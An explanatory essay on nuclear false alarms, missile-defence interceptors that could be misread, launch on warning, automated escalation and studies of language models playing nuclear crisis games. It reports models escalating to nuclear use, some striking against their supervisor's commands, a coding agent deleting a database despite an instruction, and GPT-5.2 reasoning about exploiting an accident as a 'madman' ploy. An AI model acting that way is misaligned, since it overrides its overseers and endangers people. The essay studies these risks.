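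There were no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that story a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and it somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact fault could not be reproduced.

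According to Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, the warning nearly reached President Jimmy Carter. William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, called Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other warning system had detected any missiles. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later, and his numbers do not match the 1,400 on the screens.

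The response stopped because the warning centre checked with radar sites, which were not detecting an attack. Officers had also doubted the warning from the start because tensions were fairly low.

On 3 June 1980, a failing 46-cent computer chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD regularly sent other commands a message giving the number of missiles it had detected, normally 000. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the commands received reports of two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. The error recurred three days later, while NORAD was running the computers to find its cause.

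Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The record of 1979 and 1980 supports him. Staff checked the alerts against other machines in those years, although *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a page from the Bavarian research institute bidt, argues that staff have time only to believe the machine.

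Nobody knows what an automatic defence would have done, because the United States had closed Safeguard, its only system against long-range missiles, in 1976. The response would have depended on where the defence got its data, because both faults arose in NORAD's computers and the sensors had worked correctly. Interceptors that needed a track from their own radar would have stayed in their silos, but a program that acted on the number in NORAD's message might have fired at 200 missiles that did not exist.

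The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert as it happened or Brezhnev had only read about it in the newspapers. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert with one of their own. A US defence official could not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

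### Interceptors heading for Russia

Russia would almost certainly detect interceptors from Alaska, because many of them would fly towards it. A North Korean missile aimed at the United States would probably fly north, passing over or near eastern Russia. Defense One's *If North Korea Fires an ICBM* (2017) quotes Joshua Pollack, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, who calculated that defending a West Coast target would require hitting the warhead above the Russian Far East. General Lori Robinson, then head of NORAD, said of the problem, "It's something we're aware of".

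The crew could wait and hit the warhead on its way down, closer to America. A Cornell University researcher thought this might be more accurate, since the interceptor and warhead would approach each other more slowly. But Pollack pointed out that the crew would probably have to fire early from Alaska to leave time for a second shot from California. This gives them a reason to intercept the warhead closer to Russia.

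The United States would fire four or five interceptors at each missile. If one hit, the others would fly on and mostly burn up as they re-entered the atmosphere over Russia. In the Bering Strait story there is no missile to hit, so every interceptor would fly on.

Russia's radars have improved since they missed a North Korean space launch in 2009. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, said in The National Interest's *Could a North Korean ICBM Test Trigger a Nuclear War* (2017) that they now covered nearly every direction. Much less is public about Chinese radars. Interceptors fired west from Alaska would also approach Russia long before China, so Russia is more likely to misread them.

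### What a radar crew could tell

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, argued in The Daily Beast's *How a North Korean Missile Could Accidentally Trigger a U.S.-Russia Nuclear War* that an interceptor's path might look much like a nuclear missile's to Russia, especially to an operator under stress. Elaine Bunn, who later ran nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon, wrote in 2004 that Washington should work out how to notify Russia of interceptor launches in a crisis because Russia might misidentify them, according to Business Insider's *The US's best defense against a North Korean nuke*.

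A Russian officer who knew the rockets had come from Fort Greely in Alaska might still fear they were nuclear missiles. The United States keeps no nuclear missiles there, but Robert Gates said while he was defence secretary that the Russians were convinced Washington planned to hide some in interceptor silos. Vladimir Putin told the film director Oliver Stone that interceptor launchers could be converted within hours.

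Podvig thinks the danger is small. He told The National Interest that an unexpected launch from Alaska would probably set off an alarm, but that the Russian system is designed to handle such events. Thomas Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also thought the United States should not worry about Russia's reaction, because honest Russian experts know that a few dozen interceptors do not threaten their country's arsenal.

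The small number of rockets is the best argument that Russia would not mistake the launch for an attack meant to disarm it. Such an attack would need hundreds of warheads arriving at silos, submarine bases and command posts at about the same time, while this launch would send four rockets towards an empty part of Siberia.

A false alarm could trigger the launch of more than four interceptors, though. Global Eye detected a series of launches. At four interceptors per missile, responding to ten missiles that didn't exist would use all forty interceptors at Fort Greely. Forty rockets would be too few to disarm Russia, but they might be enough to worry China, which has a smaller arsenal, or to look like an attack on a capital.

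The alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended when officers compared one set of instruments with another and found no missiles. The same check would not settle an alarm caused by interceptors, because they are real rockets. A Russian officer who checked a radar against a satellite would find that they agreed, but no sensor measures what the rockets are for.

### The Norwegian rocket

A similar misreading happened on 25 January 1995, when American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. According to Postol's data, it rose to 1,383 kilometres in just under 12 minutes and landed about 1,800 kilometres from its launch site after 22 minutes.

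Russian radar operators thought it could be a Trident, an American nuclear missile fired from a submarine. Opening a war with a single Trident made some sense, because a large nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can blind radars for tens of minutes, and an attacker might set one off to hide the missiles that followed. The main weakness in the argument from numbers is that an attack by hundreds of missiles could start with one.

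Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. It gave the launch site but no exact time, because the timing depended on the weather.

Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects many accounts of what happened next, and they differ widely. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm reached the briefcase but reportedly never reached the crews who would have launched the missiles.

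Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. The Kremlin had a motive, because the war in Chechnya was making its army look weak. So did the officers who ran the warning system, who were trying to fend off a takeover by another branch. Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten.

Podvig's version is more convincing than the most frightening ones. He spoke to people who knew how the system worked, while the claim that generals told Yeltsin to launch is based on little more than somebody's belief. Nearly everyone agrees, though, that within minutes the radar data showed the rocket flying away from Russia, towards Spitsbergen. The Nuclear Museum points out that Russian satellites were also watching the American missile fields around the clock, so Yeltsin could probably see that no mass attack was under way.

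Those satellites later failed. Russia had two replacements in orbit in 2017, and Postol counted four in 2022. He argues that they still cannot watch most of the world's oceans for submarine launches.

### Launch on warning

A government may plan to launch on warning because it fears losing its silo missiles, but this leaves its leaders very little time to decide.

American satellites can give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from Russia. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven of those minutes to decide. According to a 1975 RAND report, Minuteman missiles would be at a high altitude about seven minutes after the decision.

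Russia has much less time if the attack comes from submarines. Postol estimates that its leaders would get seven or eight minutes' warning, and he compares this with the time they would need to launch:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Attacking missiles rise above the radar's horizon | 1 |
| Radars track them and estimate the attack's size and direction | 1 |
| Leaders confer and decide | 1 to 3 |
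| The order travels to the crews, who authenticate it | 2 to 4 |
| Crews carry out the launch | 1 to 3 |
| Russian missiles get clear of their silos | 1 |
| Total | 7 to 13 |

With eight minutes' warning, the quickest version of the sequence would finish with a minute to spare, and the slowest would finish five minutes too late. Nobody would have time to call Washington and ask about the launch. Interceptors fired from Alaska would leave more time to reconsider, because rockets from there would take much longer than eight minutes to reach Moscow.

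Sources disagree on whether Russia would launch on warning. Podvig says its standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and that it has no launch-on-warning posture in peacetime. The National Security Archive (2019) thinks remarks Putin made in October 2018 strongly suggest the opposite. Both could be right if Russia would wait longer in peacetime than in a crisis, but the United States is most likely to fire interceptors during a crisis.

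For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which ruled out a reply within minutes. The Pentagon believes it is now moving towards launch on warning, with new silos and satellites. If so, the ending of the Bering Strait story is more plausible today than it was when Arnold and Toner wrote it.

#### Odom's objection

In the autumn of 1979, soon after planners had added launching under attack to the American war plan, William Odom wanted the option cancelled. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the country's missiles were under attack. Missiles launched under attack would also be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty, and their explosions could destroy American missiles arriving later.

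At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom to say that a warning system had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. The warning was false, but Odom told Brzezinski that it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). The following March, the Soviet Union launched real missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that one missile's possible path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers had to hold an emergency conference.

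Estimates of false alarms support Odom's view. In 1969 a White House analyst estimated that a new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Even if a real attack came once a century, which is a pessimistic assumption, there would be 100 false alarms for every true one, so 99% of the satellite's alarms would be false. The same analyst reported that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false.

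Supporters of launch on warning replied that two different kinds of sensor would almost never make a mistake at the same moment. That is a good reason to have both, but in 1979 a single computer fault displayed a false attack on screens at three headquarters at once.

Their stronger argument was about deterrence. In 1970 Harold Brown, who became defence secretary in 1977, thought that Soviet leaders would hesitate to attack silos that might be empty when their warheads arrived. President Ronald Reagan's policy was to avoid relying on launch on warning but leave the Soviet Union unsure whether the United States would do it. That uncertainty may well have discouraged an attack, but it could also have encouraged Soviet officers to assume the worst about an unexplained American launch.

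Odom lost the argument. George W. Bush, as a candidate, criticised keeping American missiles on high alert, and Barack Obama called for less reliance on launching under attack, but neither president ended the practice.

### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that might kill its leaders before they could give an order. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system often called the Dead Hand. In popular accounts, a computer monitors for signs of nuclear war and launches every missile in Russia without human approval.

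The documented version of Perimeter is semi-automatic. It could work only under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who studied nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people would make the decision, with so much of the process automated.

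Much remains unknown, including how the conditions are measured and how much Russia has changed the system since. In 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Postol says that Russian forces will launch automatically under certain conditions, but his slides support this with calculations of warning time, not evidence about how Perimeter works.

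If the documented version of Perimeter is right, stray interceptors could not set it off, because they carry no explosives and so would cause no nuclear explosions for it to detect. Perimeter may even make a hasty reply less likely, because leaders who trust that their country will strike back after their deaths have less reason to fire at the first alarm.

Russia's missile defence is more dangerous in this respect. The interceptors around Moscow still depend on nuclear warheads, as Safeguard's did, and a mistaken launch could detonate one while other countries were trying to work out whether a war had begun.

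### Destroying missiles before they launch

The easiest time to destroy a missile is before it takes off. Military planners call this period "left of launch" because it is to the left of the launch on a timeline, and several governments treat attacks during it as part of missile defence. South Korea's Kill Chain plan is to strike North Korean missiles that are about to launch. Japan decided in 2022 to buy long-range missiles that could hit launch sites. President Trump's order for Golden Dome called for the ability to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch".

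An attack of this kind needs strike weapons or a cyber attack. If a false detection sets one off, the opponent would be right to believe it is under attack, because missiles are landing on its territory. The order that grew from destroying one launcher to destroying 40 sites would count as missile defence under this definition.

Leaders who expect such an attack may also prepare to fire early. A September 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. A conventional strike on a launcher could hit a nearby command post or cut the telephone lines.

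Even ordinary interceptors look more threatening when their owner also has weapons that can destroy missiles on the ground. If a hypothetical country had 300 long-range missiles, and four American interceptors always stopped one of them, the 44 interceptors could stop 11, or about 4% of a full attack. But if an American first strike had already destroyed 270 of the missiles, the interceptors could stop 11 of the remaining 30, or about 37%.

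Sankaran and Fetter trace this worry to the 1950s and 1960s, when American analysts realised that national missile defences could give both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. The two superpowers limited their defences by treaty in 1972, and the United States left that treaty in 2002. In 2019 Putin and Xi Jinping jointly declared that unrestricted American missile defence threatened strategic stability.

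American officials long answered that the system was too small to matter. The Arms Control Association's *Current U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance* says a 2022 policy review repeated that the system was neither intended nor able to defeat Russian or Chinese missiles. Trump's order dropped that reassurance by calling for a shield against "peer" adversaries as well.

### Launch notices and hotlines

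The obvious way to keep an opponent from misunderstanding a launch is to tell them what it is. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. In 1976 they agreed on short coded messages for nuclear emergencies, so that nobody would lose time drafting and translating a letter. Since 1988 they have also had an agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before testing long-range ballistic missiles.

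An interception, unlike a test, can't be announced a day ahead. Jeffrey Lewis points out that the president would probably learn of one only after it had happened. A useful message would have to go out automatically as the interceptors left their silos, giving their number, purpose and expected path. The National Interest's *Why Russia Should Fear North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missiles* (2017) recommends agreeing on the arrangements with Russia beforehand.

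After the Norwegian rocket launch, the United States and Russia planned a centre in Moscow where their officers would share warning data. It never opened. A reporter who visited the site in 2001 found boarded-up windows, graffiti and signs that young people went there to drink beer. The Obama administration tried to revive the idea under another name and also failed.

The position became worse in one important respect in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired. It had barred both countries from converting interceptor launchers to hold offensive missiles, which is what Russian officials feared at Fort Greely. The separate 1988 agreement on test launches did not expire with it.

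Washington and Beijing have hotlines but no comparable agreement to announce missile launches. The hotlines have not always helped. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said the two countries had agreed to set up new military channels.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* reports that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the power to decide on nuclear war. That agreement would not have prevented the Bering Strait accident, because Global Eye fires only non-nuclear interceptors and human commanders in China order the nuclear strike.

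A notice also has to reach the right people, which Norway's failed to do in 1995, and they have to believe it. A country launching a surprise attack would have good reason to claim that its missiles were only interceptors. Lewis suggests letting Russian and American inspectors visit each other's missile defence sites to confirm that there are no nuclear warheads there, which would make such a notice somewhat easier to believe.

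In the Bering Strait story, Russia would receive an automatic notice that the United States was shooting down a missile, but Russian officers would look for that missile and find none. They might conclude that the notice was a lie. If the two countries were sharing warning data, the Americans could learn from the same discrepancy that their own system had fired at a glare.

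## Escalation between automated systems

In the Bering Strait story, an American machine fires by mistake, but Chinese officers order the response. If China's defences also fired automatically, the two systems could exchange fire before any officer understood the first alarm.

A war that began this way would be inadvertent escalation, because it would result from a misreading. This differs from an accidental firing, which nobody on the firing side intended, and from deliberate escalation, in which leaders choose a bigger attack and expect the enemy to see it as one. An accidental firing can lead to inadvertent escalation, as it would if interceptors were fired at a glare and a war started because China misread them.

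People can also escalate a war by mistake without automated systems. The Pentagon's *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014) describes a simulated war in which China and the United States each misjudged how the other would respond. China deliberately avoided striking American forces, but did not realise that another of its attacks was already enough to bring the United States into the war. The United States then struck the Chinese mainland, which crossed China's own red line.

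Automated defences would store such red lines as rules. The opponent could not see those rules, and the machines might apply them within seconds.

### How one shot becomes 58

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait, and each has programmed its drones and missile batteries to answer an intrusion with slightly more force than the intruder used. Side A fires one shot at a drone that strayed over the line. Side B's software classifies that shot as an intrusion and replies with 1.5 times as much fire. Side A's software classifies the reply as a new intrusion and responds with 1.5 times the force of that reply.

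If each reply is *r* times the last, reply number *n* contains *r*^*n* shots. With *r* at 1.5 and one reply every ten seconds, the exchange grows like this (the numbers of shots are rounded):

| Reply | Seconds since the first shot | Shots in this reply | Total shots so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 50 | 8 | 21 |
| 10 | 100 | 58 | 171 |
| 15 | 150 | 438 | 1,312 |

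The tenth reply comes less than two minutes after the exchange begins and accounts for a third of all the shots fired by then. If an officer took ten minutes to approve each reply, the tenth would come after an hour and 40 minutes, and there would be time for a few telephone calls before it.

When the factor is below 1, the exchange dies out. If each reply is half the size of the last, an exchange that opens with 16 shots continues with 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then stops. At exactly 1, the two sides keep firing at the same rate until somebody intervenes or their ammunition runs out.

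If the two sides have different factors, the product of the factors determines whether the exchange grows or fades. If A returns 1.5 times the fire it receives and B returns 0.5 times, each full round multiplies the fire by 0.75, so the exchange fades. B can therefore end it alone, although it has to accept more fire than it returns. Similarly, experts in a tabletop wargame on uncrewed craft thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused or cheated, Breaking Defense reports, because this would still reduce the risk of accidents and algorithm-driven escalation.

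An exchange can grow even if nobody chooses a factor above 1. A rule to match the enemy shot for shot has a factor of 1.5 if the radars count three missiles for every two, which can happen when software fails to merge reports from several radars. Defensive fire can multiply as well. If the United States fired four interceptors at a false track, and an opponent's defences mistook them for attacking missiles and fired four interceptors at each, the opponent would fire 16. The United States would then need 64 to respond in the same way, which is more than it has. In practice, most of these interceptors would never come within reach of the other side's defences.

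Testing each system separately would not reveal the problem, because each side's rule might look reasonable on its own. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that errors that are acceptable in one system can compound when several interact, and that developers still test AI systems in isolation. Rival navies can hardly test their systems together, because each keeps its rules secret.

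The arithmetic gives only the number of shots, not their targets. Drones could exchange 171 shots over a strait without hitting a city. The exchange would reach cities only if the systems' rules allowed new targets as it grew, or if a leader ordered a wider attack. The rules might, for example, allow a system to answer a large salvo by striking the bases that launched it, including some in towns.

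### The flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, calls this kind of runaway exchange a "flash war". The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the losses at about $1 trillion.

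American regulators described the mechanism in a joint report that September. An investment fund was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

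None of these programs had to malfunction. The fund's program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but much of that trading was machines reselling to each other.

After the crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, which halt trading if a price moves too quickly. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that competition pushes each side to go faster to keep up, and asked whether military systems could escalate in ways that people would struggle to control.

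*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is a collection of stories about how AI could lead to the deaths of nearly everyone. In one, countries guard their borders with millions of drones and program red lines directly into them. The automated policies start out small in scope but are "overly zealous in their counterattacks", so one violation sets off a response that crosses a deeper red line, and the responses escalate until the whole world is at war.

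The story gives a political reason why the factor might rise above 1. Leaders tighten the drones' rules during negotiations to look tough, and loosening them would look weak. But the story gives no probabilities, and it assumes drone fleets that can keep fighting as the people behind them die. Johnson's *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* uses fiction more modestly, to imagine how AI-enabled weapons in a small conflict between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait might unintentionally lead to a nuclear exchange.

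### Missiles are slower than trades

Trading programs can reply to each other in a fraction of a second, but a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. If each side waited for missiles to land before replying, ten replies would take more than three hours. An exchange at ten-second intervals is realistic only if the systems respond to launches or are very close together.

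*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) cites an argument that the speed of combat will eventually require faster reactions than people can manage, and gives the Phalanx gun as an example. But Phalanx has a very short range and shoots at the incoming missile, not at whoever launched it. Most of the fastest automatic weapons in service work this way, and they are poorly suited to escalating a war.

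Limited ammunition would also cap the damage, but it would not give people much more time to stop the exchange. In the example above, side A would have fired 103 shots by the tenth reply, so a single large American destroyer, which has 96 launch cells, would have run out. A fleet with ten times as many missiles could continue for nearly six more replies, which would take less than a minute.

Pauses are harder to arrange between armed forces than between traders. All the trades in those futures contracts went through one exchange, which could stop everybody at once. Two navies have no shared authority that can stop both. Either can order its own weapons to hold fire, but it may be hit while it waits. However, air defences rarely fire, while trading programs are active all day, so a loop has far fewer chances to begin.

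A government that can safely wait before responding has less reason to automate its response. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the effect of AI on the risk of nuclear war depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait until the confusion of the first few minutes clears, but one that keeps all its missiles in silos may think it has to respond immediately.

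The comparison with markets fits drones and ships at close quarters best and nuclear missiles worst, because people still give the orders for nuclear missiles.

### Wargames with autonomous weapons

No public case shows two countries' automated weapons escalating against each other, so most of the evidence comes from wargames. In 2020 RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory report based partly on a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The players signalled resolve by setting their systems to different levels of autonomy, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

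A commander who switches to automatic mode to look determined gives up the time in which someone could correct a mistake. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially those meant to calm a crisis. A single wargame can reveal such a danger but not how often it would occur.

Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, cites a 2021 study that found wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. The automation may have caused this, or designers may simply have used computers more in games about nuclear war.

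### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models. The best-known early experiment, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, used five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) explains that one model played all eight countries in a 14-day simulation. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and another model worked out the consequences. The researchers ran each simulation ten times.

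All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in their summary that peaceful actions were still more common than aggressive ones and that nuclear attacks were rare. The worst model was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training on human feedback, so it is a poor guide to the models people use.

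Fujimoto and Benz also summarise a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent it. A written instruction was not enough to stop them, as with the coding agent that deleted a database.

#### Payne's nuclear crises

In the most detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

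| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones are for attacks on an enemy's homeland. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of a tactical weapon, so a model that only threatened a strategic attack could still count in the table's first column of results.

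News coverage often cited a figure of 95%, which in Payne's paper is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes this signalling as threatening nuclear strikes, and others have repeated the figure as the share of games with nuclear use. The results are still worrying when read correctly, because the percentages in the table imply that at least one side reached the tactical level in 16 or more of the 21 games.

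The models rarely backed down, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, and 18% of the time after an action at the tactical level or above. For the two navies, this would mean that most replies were at least as large as the previous move.

Payne also included accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. The game told the model that this was an accident, but did not tell its opponent. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign "strictly limited to military targets" in the disputed area, and the game turned it into all-out war. This resembles the feared case in which a narrow order leads to strikes on many cities, except that the attack widened because of Payne's rules,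 not a fault in the model.

Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it had an opportunity to use a "madman" strategy, because its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A human leader might do the same, but one who wanted to avoid a war would have a strong reason to explain the accident.

A critique posted online, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in the game could only escalate the conflict. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. Both times the game ended at once, so nobody could explain or apologise. The critique is a fair objection to treating the results as the models' own choices, especially for GPT-5.2, which never chose all-out war. Real accidents can also make an attack less severe, as when a missile fails to launch.

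According to the same critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or anything more severe in at most 11% of its actions. This is consistent with the figure of 86% of games, because games averaged nearly 16 turns and an independent 11% chance on each turn would give about an 84% chance of at least one such action per game. An automated system that makes many decisions during a crisis therefore needs a very low error rate for each one.

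### Why the results vary so much

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of Payne's open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that the rules of a war game affect escalation more than the choice of AI model does. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players could write their own moves and set their own goals, and they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear war.

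League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered. Others attribute the escalation to the training texts, which contain much more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model to distinguish between these explanations. If they are right that explicit goals drive escalation, missile defence would still be at risk, because a military system normally has an explicit objective.

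Small changes to a language model's settings or instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter rebuilt part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words telling it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

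But instructions can also make a model more aggressive, even when they seem unrelated to the decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a game where one country had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. In one version, the nuclear-armed country was already winning easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the added instruction asked for analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

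A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, with five possible answers ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, and the share of answers that involved either a threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%.

All three 2026 studies with published rates included GPT-5.2. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario in Touchent's. The games were very different, and Touchent told the model in the prompt that launching would win immediately, so a figure for how often GPT-5.2 would start a nuclear war means little without a description of the situation and the wording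 of the question.

### From the game to a real command post

Most of these experiments reward players for winning an imaginary conflict, and the setup reveals or strongly suggests to the models that they are in a simulation. Touchent had to present the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. Fixed menus also leave out many options a real adviser would suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their crisis scenarios, the models chose it 19% of the time.

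There is little to compare the results with, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war and few of the studies had human players. Jensen and colleagues mention one exception, a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.

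Missile-defence systems in service, such as Patriot and Aegis, also work differently. They apply rules that people wrote in advance, and they do not devise a strategy or account for whether a response looks weak. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He is more concerned about models that advise people, which some militaries already use.

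When an officer consults a model in a crisis, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched in only 43% of the crisis prompts. In 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer would probably ask only once and have no way of knowing that a second answer might differ.

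An automated adviser would make a mistake harder to explain afterwards. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning that if a military AI system causes an accident that looks like aggression, calming the other side will be exceedingly difficult. Governments usually settle such incidents by agreeing on what went wrong. If engineers can't explain why the system acted, the government that owns it can't credibly promise that the accident won't happen again.

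## What human approval catches and misses

The most common safeguard against an automated attack is to require a person's approval. The argument is that even if software turns an order to strike one launcher into a list of 40 sites, no missile launches until an officer agrees, and an officer who expected one target will refuse to approve 40.

For approval to work, the officer needs time to check the list against information from outside the software that produced it, such as a copy of the original order. The officer also needs the authority to refuse and must be willing to use it, perhaps in the middle of a war with a general waiting for an answer. Without these conditions, somebody will still approve the list, but the approval won't protect anyone.

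### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more and rated the warning highly reliable. Relations with Washington were terrible because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people.

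Petrov decided the warning was false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats the common story that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but Petrov said he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

The program compared bright spots with the pattern of a launch. Petrov had learned in training that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but nobody had written a rule about that. He knew the satellite system had entered service only the year before, and he did not fully trust it. The operators watching the satellite's pictures told him they could not see a missile.

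Petrov had a few minutes to think, and judging such warnings was his job. His willingness to hold this one back is harder to explain. He later put the odds that it was real at about 50-50. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought any of his colleagues, who were trained to obey, would have passed the warning on. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the logbook.

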